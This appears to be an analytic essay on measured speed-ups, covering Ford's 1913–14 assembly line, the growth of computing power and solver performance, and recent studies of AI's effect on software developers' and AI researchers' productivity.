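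The powered chain arrived in January 1914, and in late February Ford raised the first line to about waist height because stooping slowed the men down. Tall men worked on a line 26¾ inches high and short men on two lines 24½ inches high. But Ford had already achieved about nine-tenths of the saving in hours by December 1913, so the chain, which most people picture when they think of the assembly line, can explain only a small part of it.

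The factor of 8 is only approximate. The August figure includes the 80 carriers, while the October line used "no helpers" and relied on parts that somebody must have piled up nearby. If the later figures leave those people out, the fair comparison is between assemblers only, whose time fell from 9 hours 28 minutes to 93 minutes, a factor of 6.1. The blog's extracts also give a different starting time, 14 hours, which would raise the factor to 9. They give 2,080 hours of labour for the 1,212 chassis completed on the best-known day, which is 103 minutes each rather than 93. (A total of 1,880 hours would give 93, so this may be a misprint.) The comparison is also between an average over a slow month, August, and a single day in April.

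A factor between 6 and 9 seems safe. Percentages have caused further confusion. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes efficient manufacturing, reports a 900% increase in labour productivity in final assembly, while WardsAuto, a trade publication, reports a 90% gain. Taken literally, these are factors of 10 and 1.9. The 90% figure is probably the fall in labour per chassis, which was 88%, mislabelled as a productivity gain.

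### What the 93 minutes measures

On 30 April 1914 the three lines together completed 1,212 chassis in eight hours. The Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Chassis on the Assembly Line at the Highland Park* also gives more than 1,200 for that month. At 1,200 chassis in 28,800 seconds, one was finished every 24 seconds. If each took 93 minutes of labour, the lines needed

1,200 × 93 / 480 ≈ 230 workers

on an eight-hour shift. That is fewer than the 330 who had worked on stationary chassis in August, and they produced almost six times as many per hour. The comparison flatters the throughput gain somewhat, because demand was low in August.

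The 2021 museum article instead says the three lines produced "a finished Model T every 93 minutes". At that rate they would have made five cars a day. The article also says the magneto line finished one magneto every 13 minutes, but it finished one every 27 seconds. Other pages from the museum correctly report man-hours per car. The Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant, 1915* gives a bit more than one and a half, compared with twelve and a half for stationary assembly.

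The figure of about one and a half man-hours covers only the assembly of the chassis, though some sources apply it to the whole car. The Henry Ford's *Car Body Assembly Line at Ford's Highland Park Plant, circa 1914* describes a Model T as "fully assembled" in just over that time. Yet the photograph it accompanies shows men fitting folding tops to bodies on a separate line, and the figure excludes their labour. Weber's article in *Assembly* lists the 45 operations on the chassis lines, in the last of which a man drove the chassis out to the body line, where bodies slid down a chute from the second floor. *Henry Ford*, an online textbook chapter, correctly gives 24 seconds between cars but says that workers could assemble "an entire car" in 90 minutes. The engine alone took almost four hours of labour to assemble at the time.

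Arnold's figures allow only a rough estimate of the elapsed time for a chassis. In the stationary layout he describes, five assemblers worked on each chassis, so 9 hours 28 minutes of assemblers' labour would have taken about two hours. The later lines were 300 feet long. If they held a chassis every 12 feet, as the stationary layout did, each line had 25 in progress. With one finished every 71 seconds, a chassis spent about half an hour on the line. On these assumptions, final assembly became about 4 times faster in elapsed time, half the gain in labour time. The elapsed time for a whole car, from casting the engine block to fitting the body, must have been far longer than half an hour.

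### Labour for the whole car

The best available figure for the whole car comes from *Ford versus `Fordism'* (Williams, Haslam and Williams, 1992), which concludes that Ford cut the labour hours in a Model T by two-thirds between 1909 and 1919. Output per labour hour therefore rose by a factor of 3 in ten years, or 11.6% a year, compared with a factor of 8 in eight months for the chassis.

The gain was probably more than threefold. Ford built more of each car himself over time, so the later hours include work that suppliers had done earlier. In 1913, for example, Ford still bought bodies from outside firms, so the labour that went into them did not appear in his factory's hours. A comparison that held the work constant would show a larger fall in hours, though it is hard to say how much larger.

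The savings from assembly cannot explain the whole fall in labour per car. The five savings in the table of jobs, counting four pistons per car, add up to about 19 hours. That would be two-thirds of the labour in a car only if the whole car had taken 29 hours at the start. But those five jobs alone took 25 hours as late as 1913, which would leave less than four hours for all the casting, machining, painting and other work. So most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, or from later improvements. Under Amdahl's law, an eightfold gain in one modest part of the work could never have made the whole car eight times quicker to build.

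Clarke (1990), in *What in the F---'s name is Fordism*, makes a similar point in terms of money. The chassis line saved about 10 hours of labour, or $2.50 in wages, on a car that sold for around $500. At the same wage, all five savings together were worth about $5, or 1% of the price. Ford says that refining the assembly line over the years helped lower the price from $850 to less than $300. The wages saved in 1913–14 would account for only about 1% of that reduction. A faster line also saved floor space and probably tied up less money in unfinished cars, but those savings would have had to be very large to make up the difference.

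Other factories that adopted Ford's system also had productivity gains closer to the whole-car figure than to the famous one. *Diffusion of Fordism to Britain*, an economic history paper, puts the typical increase at around 100%, or a factor of 2.

### How much the line itself contributed

Ford's output was growing fast before the chassis line opened. The company made 10,660 cars in its 1909 business year, 68,773 in 1912 and 170,211 in 1913, a sixteenfold increase in four years. In 1914, the first full year of the line, it made about 200,000, and output rose to a peak of 1.8 million in 1923, according to The Henry Ford. These figures measure throughput, and part of the increase came from more workers and factory space. But the growth up to 1913 shows that Ford could mass-produce cars without a moving chassis line.

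Much of the earlier improvement came from machine tools. The Henry Ford's *The Model T & The Assembly Line* shows a large milling machine of 1912 that performed just two steps on the engine's cylinder block. Ford also stopped grouping machines by type and placed them, and even the furnaces, in the order the work needed them. The distance an engine casting travelled during machining fell from 4,000 feet to 334. The new layout also brought work to the worker, but it was in the machine shops, and the chassis figures don't include its effect.

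Accurate machining made the parts interchangeable, so assemblers did not have to file them to fit. Freethink's *How Ford built "an efficiency engine" around the Model T* adds that Ford, unlike most carmakers, did not need to test an engine before mounting it. The line required interchangeable parts, since one badly fitting part would have held up every car behind it. Clarke says that once Ford had them, the line was "almost a formality". But interchangeable parts cannot explain the eightfold gain, because the stationary assemblers of August 1913 already used them.

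Some of the labour savings came from changes to the car's design. In May 1913 Ford lengthened a cross member of the frame, which eliminated two separate brackets. The Model T club estimates that if fitting the brackets took one minute per car, the change saved over 3,300 hours a year, along with 1.2 million screws and as many nuts. This saving is part of the fall in labour for the whole car, but the change came before the chassis trials and so does not affect their results.

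Historians disagree about how much the line mattered. Clarke calls it a small part of what Ford achieved. Williams and his co-authors credit continuous improvement in the flow of work through the factory, and they and others later wrote a chapter titled *The Myth of the Line*. But Wilson and McKinlay's *Rethinking the assembly line* (2010) drew on newer, more detailed data and found that Ford used the line intensively to raise productivity, though less rigidly than historians had thought. *Reconsidering Ford's Highland Park assembly line* also reports that new data strengthen the evidence for the line's effect on labour productivity.

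These views conflict less than they seem to. The chassis trials are good evidence that reorganising final assembly saved most of its labour, since the product, the parts and the factory hardly changed over those eight months. But final assembly was too small a part of the job for this to transform the labour needed for a whole car. The line's indirect effect remains an open question. Arnold wrote that the chassis results prompted a serious search for savings elsewhere in the factory, and Clarke argues that dividing the work so finely made every bottleneck obvious. If the line led engineers to improve other departments, it deserves credit for some of those gains, but hours per job cannot measure that influence.

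### Turnover and the five-dollar day

The labour times also leave out the cost of finding people willing to do the work. By late 1913 labour turnover at Ford had reached 380%, which The Henry Ford attributes to workers' dislike of the new methods. At that rate, Ford would have had to hire nearly 900 people a year to keep 230 places on the chassis lines filled, and the average worker would have stayed about three months. But the chassis line was only a few months old by then, so if the figure covers the whole year, much of the turnover must have had other causes, such as repetitive work in the machine shops.

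In January 1914 Ford announced pay of five dollars for an eight-hour day, in place of $2.34 for nine hours. According to Clarke, turnover then fell below 15% and absenteeism from 10% to less than 0.5%. To qualify for the higher pay, workers needed six months' service and had to satisfy the company about their morals and personal habits, which a new Sociological Department investigated.

In the last step of the chassis trials, between December 1913 and April 1914, labour per chassis fell from 2 hours 38 minutes to 1 hour 33 minutes. Ford raised the lines and added the chains in those months, but he also doubled pay, shortened the working day and stopped losing experienced workers. Arnold's figures are not enough to separate these effects, so some of the 1.7-fold gain may have come from a more settled and better-paid workforce.

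The pay rise also cancelled much of the money saved. For a worker who qualified for the full five dollars, the hourly wage rose from 26 cents to 62.5 cents, 2.4 times as much. At those rates, the labour cost of a chassis fell from $3.24 to 97 cents, a factor of 3.3, while the labour time fell by a factor of 8. The labour cost of an engine fell only from $2.57 to $2.48, although the job took less than half the time, and the cost of assembling a piston rose.

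## Computing since hand calculation

The changes at Ford cut labour time by factors of 2 to 9. The speedups usually quoted for computing are in the trillions, because they compare electronic arithmetic with arithmetic on paper. Complete tasks have generally sped up much less than the arithmetic inside them, and at least one everyday task has become slower on many machines.

### Clerks, calculators and computers on one scale

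The longest series comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He rated 253 devices by how much faster they computed than a person working by hand. His unit is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80.

Before the Second World War almost all commercial calculators were built only to add, so he compared addition times. One source was a 1909 booklet from the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine, which was six times faster. The comparison is cleaner than most because the same clerk did the same task both ways, although Burroughs was trying to sell the machine.

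How much an abacus speeds up calculation depends on the user's skill. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers on an abacus, while the US Army's best operator in Japan took 120 seconds with an electric calculator. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as someone working by hand, but that a user with the lowest Japanese licence was only 10% faster than someone working by hand.

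For computers he drew on several measures. One, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, rates a machine as

(6 + log₂ memory + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

where word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. For recent machines he used standard tests that include playing chess, compressing files and simulating weather, and he linked all the measures into one index.

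By this index, computing power rose by a factor of 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006, or 20% a year. The cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation. Wages also rose, so the working time needed to pay for it fell by a factor of 73 trillion. In an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus counted from 1900 and found a factor of 1 to 5 trillion, or 30 to 35% a year. The totals are similar because computing improved little between 1850 and 1900, but the later start makes the annual rate much higher.

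The index also counts memory and word length, so the trillions are not purely gains in speed. To check the index, Nordhaus had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on plain arithmetic. A trillion additions took 315 seconds, which makes the Dell about 22 billion times as fast as a person at adding. With Moravec's mix of seven additions to one multiplication, the factor is roughly 46 billion. Moravec's full formula gives 470 billion, so memory and word length must account for the other factor of ten. The index gives 410 billion, so linking the different measures seems to have caused little error.

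### When the pace changed

The table gives the median device of each period. The annual rates are converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic ones.

| Period | Computing power (by hand = 1) | Annual rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 6% |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 2% |
| 1940s | 1,670 | 21% |
| 1950s | 118,000 | 60% |
| 1960s | 2.9 million | 55% |
| 1970s | 75 million | 28% |
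| 1980s | 150 million | 8% |
| 1990s | 40 billion | 71% |
| 2000–06 | 840 billion | 44% |

A statistical test dates the break in the cost trend to 1944, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The evidence for slow progress before then is limited. Nordhaus considers only 12 of his pre-1940 devices reasonably reliable, and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. But an error of that size is too small to explain the rise in the rate of progress from a few per cent to about 50%.

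The 8% figure for the 1980s is probably misleading. The median machine of that decade had half as much memory as the median machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had entered the sample. The cost of computing kept falling quickly.

The computer scientist Jim Gray found three periods instead of two. In *What Next?* (1999), he measured price-performance, the amount of computing a system does for its price. Price-performance doubled every seven years (10% a year) from 1890 to 1960, before transistors took over; every 2.3 years (35% a year) from 1955 to 1985; and every year (100% a year) after that.

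The two series agree well after the war. Nordhaus's costs halved about every two years between 1955 and 1985 and about once a year after that. The series differ before the war, probably because Gray's first period runs to 1960 and includes the early electronic computers. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 4,300 between the late nineteenth century and the 1960s, not far from the 1,700 that a seven-year doubling would give over 75 years. But it fell by a factor of only 6 before the machines of the 1940s. Gray's seven-year doubling therefore looks like an average of several slow decades and the start of a fast period. The series are also not fully independent, since both draw on Moravec's work.

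### Moore's law and processor speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, wrote that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, measured at the chip size that made each component cheapest. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years, although Nordhaus gives it as 18 months. People often use "Moore's law" more loosely to mean that computers double in speed every 18 months or two years. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, also describes it loosely, as a doubling in the "efficiency" of microprocessors.

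Moore's law has held up well as a statement about the number of components on a chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, according to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. That is a doubling about every two years. Apple's M3 Ultra, released in March 2025, has 184 billion, which continues that rate if its two joined chips count as one.

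For decades, computing speed rose faster than the number of transistors, because makers also raised the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Between 1982 and 2001, performance in Nordhaus's index grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. The median clock speed in his data rose tenfold from the 1990s to 2000–06, reaching 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion steps per second. Clock speed then less than doubled in 20 years, from 3 GHz in an ordinary Pentium 4 in late 2005 to 5.7 GHz in AMD's fastest desktop processors in 2025, which reached that speed only in short bursts.

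Heat was the main obstacle to faster clocks. The power a chip uses rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. As long as smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, makers could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. By the mid-2000s they could hardly lower the voltage further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. A much faster clock would have produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Makers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

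Processors kept doing more work per clock cycle, so clock speed alone exaggerates the slowdown. The best measurements of this come from solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the same old single-core program on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on a modern Intel processor. The newer machine was 21 times as fast on average, although its clock was only four to five times as fast. The 21-fold gain works out to 16% a year over about 20 years. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that machines became 1,600 times as fast between 1988 and 2004, or 59% a year. The two studies measured machine speed differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

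Extra cores help most when a job consists of many independent pieces. Gray observed in 1999 that most systems that scaled well with more processors, such as databases and file servers, did work that divided naturally. The added processors raised throughput by letting these systems serve more customers at once, but he reported only modest progress in getting many processors to finish one large job sooner. Some scientific work does divide well. The largest supercomputer of 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors, and the peak speed of the leading machine had grown by 87% a year since 1993, though Nordhaus suspects that builders tuned these machines to do well on the speed test.

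A step that can't be split among cores can limit how much extra cores speed up a solver, as Amdahl's law predicts. The barrier method, a common method for large problems, runs well on many cores but needs a final clean-up step that must run sequentially. Bixby found that this step took up a growing share of the total time. In Koch and colleagues' tests, a single core was faster than eight on 4 of the 13 hardest problems that the new solvers could finish. Most of the work in those cases was in one difficult initial calculation, and the single core also ran at a higher clock speed when the others were idle.

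### Faster machines and better algorithms

Solvers are also useful because researchers have separated the gains due to faster machines from those due to better algorithms, the procedures that the programs follow. An early test of linear programming, in which the quantities in a plan can take any value, was to find the cheapest diet that met a set of nutritional needs. In 1947 solving this by hand took 120 man-days. In 1953 a similar problem took about eight hours on an electromechanical calculator, and an operator spent much of that time feeding in cards. With one operator, labour time fell by a factor of about 120. The two problems may not have been the same size. Bixby's 2012 history gives the first one 21 constraints, while his slides, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), give it nine.

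In integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories a company opens. These problems are usually much harder to solve. The table gives the later gains for both kinds of problem.

| Study | Problems | Years | Faster machines | Better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | Linear | 1988–2004 | 1,600 | 3,300 | 5.3 million |
| Koch and colleagues | Linear | 2001–20 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
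| Koch and colleagues | Integer | 2001–20 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Koch and colleagues ran solvers from about 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each generation for each problem. Algorithms improved by 22% a year for integer problems and by 12% a year for linear problems, compared with 66% a year for linear problems in Bixby's earlier period. So both sources of progress slowed for linear problems, and algorithms contributed more than single-core speed for integer problems.

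The comparison doesn't fully separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, while most of the old ones could use only one, so part of the gain credited to algorithms required both newer hardware and software that could use it. Software makers had also tuned their products to some of the test problems, which makes the new versions look better than they are.

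The largest uncertainty is what to do about problems that the old solvers could not finish. The factor of 50 covers only the 105 integer problems, out of 339, that both generations solved within a day. On one standard set of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a modern computer and a full day, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average to solve those same problems. Koch and colleagues show that an analyst could choose almost any factor by deciding how to count the failures:

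- If each solver gets an hour, and a failure counts as one hour, the factor is 37.
- With a limit of a day, and a failure counting as one day, it is 335.
- With a limit of a day, and a failure counting as 100 days, it is 8,125.

They prefer to report the factor of 50 separately from the number of newly solvable problems. This is sensible, because the old solution time for a previously unsolved problem is unknown, so its speed-up can't be calculated.

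The finding about machines may already be out of date in one respect. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the highly parallel chips that also run most AI systems. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 survey, lists graphics processors among the newer techniques.

### From keypress to screen

The programmer Dan Luu suspected that his computers felt slower than the ones he used as a child. To check, he used a high-speed camera to measure the time from when a key began to move until the character finished appearing on the screen (Luu 2017).

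| Machine | Year | Clock speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 1 MHz | 60 ms |
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 1 MHz | 30 ms |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 5 MHz | 300 ms |
| Custom PC, 165 Hz screen | 2014 | 3.5 GHz | 50 ms |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 2.3 GHz | 70 ms |
| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 4.2 GHz | 200 ms |

The PowerSpec's processor had about 500,000 times as many transistors as the Apple's and a clock 4,200 times as fast, yet it took nearly seven times as long to display a character. Luu measured the devices he happened to come across, so the table doesn't give a reliable average for either period, and the Symbolics was slower than any of the modern machines in the table. But the comparison still shows that a faster processor does not guarantee a quicker response.

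The processor caused only a small part of the delay. In *Keyboard latency*, Luu tested 21 keyboards and found that the median one took 30 milliseconds to send the signal, as long as the Apple IIe took for the whole process from keypress to display. A modern operating system also passes each keypress between several programs, which may have to wait for one another, and often prepares screen images a few frames ahead. The Apple IIe ran very simple code that wrote the character straight to the display memory.

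Some of the delay depends on the screen and keyboard attached to the computer. The PowerSpec's standard setup refreshed its screen only 30 times a second, which probably accounts for much of its 200-millisecond delay. On another PC, Luu cut the delay by 90 milliseconds by refreshing the screen 165 times a second instead of 24. By 2022 he reported that some makers had begun to sell faster keyboards.

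The extra steps also have benefits, such as letting many programs run at once on many kinds of hardware. The Mac Observer argues that few people notice the lag. Luu answers this kind of objection with research in which people detected delays of 2 milliseconds in very simple tasks and did such tasks less accurately as delays grew.

### Did spreadsheets cut weeks to seconds?

No comparable measurement supports the FohBoh post's claim about spreadsheets, because nobody timed the same planner doing the same job by hand and with a spreadsheet.

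Nordhaus's figures for hand arithmetic suggest which part of the claim is plausible. At 7 seconds each, 2,000 additions take a person almost four hours. If a spreadsheet redid them in ten seconds, that step would be 1,400 times as fast, so a factor in the thousands is quite possible for recalculation. But a person could do about 20,000 additions in a 40-hour week, so a budget that took weeks must have been enormous or involved a lot of other work, such as collecting figures, checking them and agreeing on assumptions. Suppose a budget took three weeks, or 120 hours, and planners redid its 2,000 additions by hand five times. Eliminating the arithmetic would save about 20 hours and make the whole job only 1.2 times as fast.

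Once a revision took seconds, planners may have used the time saved to try dozens of versions of a budget instead of two or three. The post has no figures on how long budgets took afterwards. Solver users did use some of their gains in speed to solve bigger problems. In a 1999 study, the largest linear problem that the test computer could handle had 1.7 million variables. By about 2020, one software company's collection of practical problems included one with more than 200 million variables, which took an hour and a half to solve.

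## Measured speed-ups from AI

Researchers have timed software developers with and without AI, which nobody did for planners and spreadsheets. In a 2025 randomised trial, AI made experienced developers slower. Other figures for AI in software work run as high as a factor of 52. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things: how long a job takes, how much code people produce, how fast a program runs, or how difficult a task AI can finish.

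### Time on real tasks

Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They completed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. The developers described each job and forecast how long it would take before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

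Jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, a speed-up factor of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown.

The trial measured labour time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. The developers recorded this time themselves. Because they had fixed the list of jobs in advance, they could not appear faster by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

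The setting was hard for AI because the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues think AI could save substantial time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. An earlier trial found a 56% speed-up, but its participants wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the material AI systems learn from.

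METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took less time with AI for both returning and new developers. The factors and ranges in the table are calculated from the reported changes in time and their confidence intervals.

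| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed-up factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.6 | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.3 | |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 | |
| First trial | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.2 | 0.92–1.6 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92–1.2 |

Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. Becker and colleagues also consider the data unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The true speed-up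 factors for late 2025 were therefore probably higher than the measured ones, but nobody knows by how much.

Labour time has also become harder to record, because some developers now run several AI agents (programs that carry out a job on their own) at once and do unrelated work while they wait. The first trial remains the best measurement of time spent on real work, but it tested tools from early 2025.

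### Output per developer

Companies already record how much their developers produce, so output is easier to measure than time. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to an early AI code-completion assistant finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%.

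*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's records for 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

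He and colleagues credit AI with only part of this increase. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46, which they got by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI and subtracting the change among the developer's colleagues in the same months. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started, give average factors of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of its effect remains uncertain.

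Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Review became the bottleneck, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, although that is a rough measure of quality. The company's AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

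The average gain from starting to use AI was 44% in codebases begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, long-established projects. The researchers regard the company's results as an upper bound for the industry because the company didn't limit its engineers' use of AI. The company played no part in the analysis, but it is anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the data.

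Code in a pull request may never reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at each stage up to the release of a new version. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

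| Output counted | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The popular figure of a 180% increase in coding activity is for commits, which rose by a factor of 2.8. Releases by the same developers rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that each stage still needs, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a simple version of their model, where code X and human effort H have equal weight and both start at 1, output is

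(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of finished work, because releases vary in size. But app stores show a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four marketplaces, but that total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and developers again chose whether to adopt AI.

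### How fast the code runs

The largest speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. The company gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

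The factor of 52 measures only how much faster the program ran, not how much faster Claude worked than a person or how much faster research went. Anthropic gives the human's working time but not Claude's, so the test provides no speed-up factor for the work of improving code.

The factor also depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up for real training, where engineers have presumably already tuned the code. The company considers comparisons between models more informative, because they all start from the same code. Mythos Preview's result was about 17 times Opus 4's, which is good evidence that Claude became much better at this kind of task within a year, although Anthropic designed, ran and reported the test itself.

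### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task AI can complete, though writers often cite it as a measure of AI's speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation does not include the time AI takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but METR doesn't report exact times because they vary so much with the setup.

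A longer horizon need not mean a larger speed-up. Suppose a developer gives AI a two-hour job that is exactly at its 50% horizon, and spends half an hour on instructions and checking. Half the time the result is good, and otherwise the developer does the job by hand. The job takes 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 hours on average, a speed-up of 1.33 times. If the horizon then doubles, AI can do four-hour jobs half the time. But if instructions and checking also take twice as long, such a job takes three hours on average, and the speed-up is the same. The developer does gain on two-hour jobs, because AI now fails at them less often.

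The 2025 trial also shows that a model's time horizon is a poor guide to how much time it saves. METR (2026) estimates a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in that trial, and less than four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023. Time horizons had therefore risen more than fifteenfold, yet AI still slowed down the developers in the trial.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated how long the horizon takes to double.

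| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the original estimates for the oldest models. For the shorter periods, changing the tasks cut the doubling time by about a fifth, so the apparent pace depends partly on METR's choice of tasks. Even with the same tasks, the doubling time is much shorter when the series starts later. The confidence intervals for single models are also wide. For example, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

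The measure is least reliable for the newest and most capable models. The revised set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR now calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that METR was finding such capabilities harder to measure.

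METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. But code that passes automated tests may not be good enough to use. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

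### The pace of AI research

AI developers are most interested in how much AI speeds up their own research. Until late 2026, most of the evidence came from asking their staff. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Respondents to a separate survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

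Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold increase in code still implies that AI more than doubled individual researchers' output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

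The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

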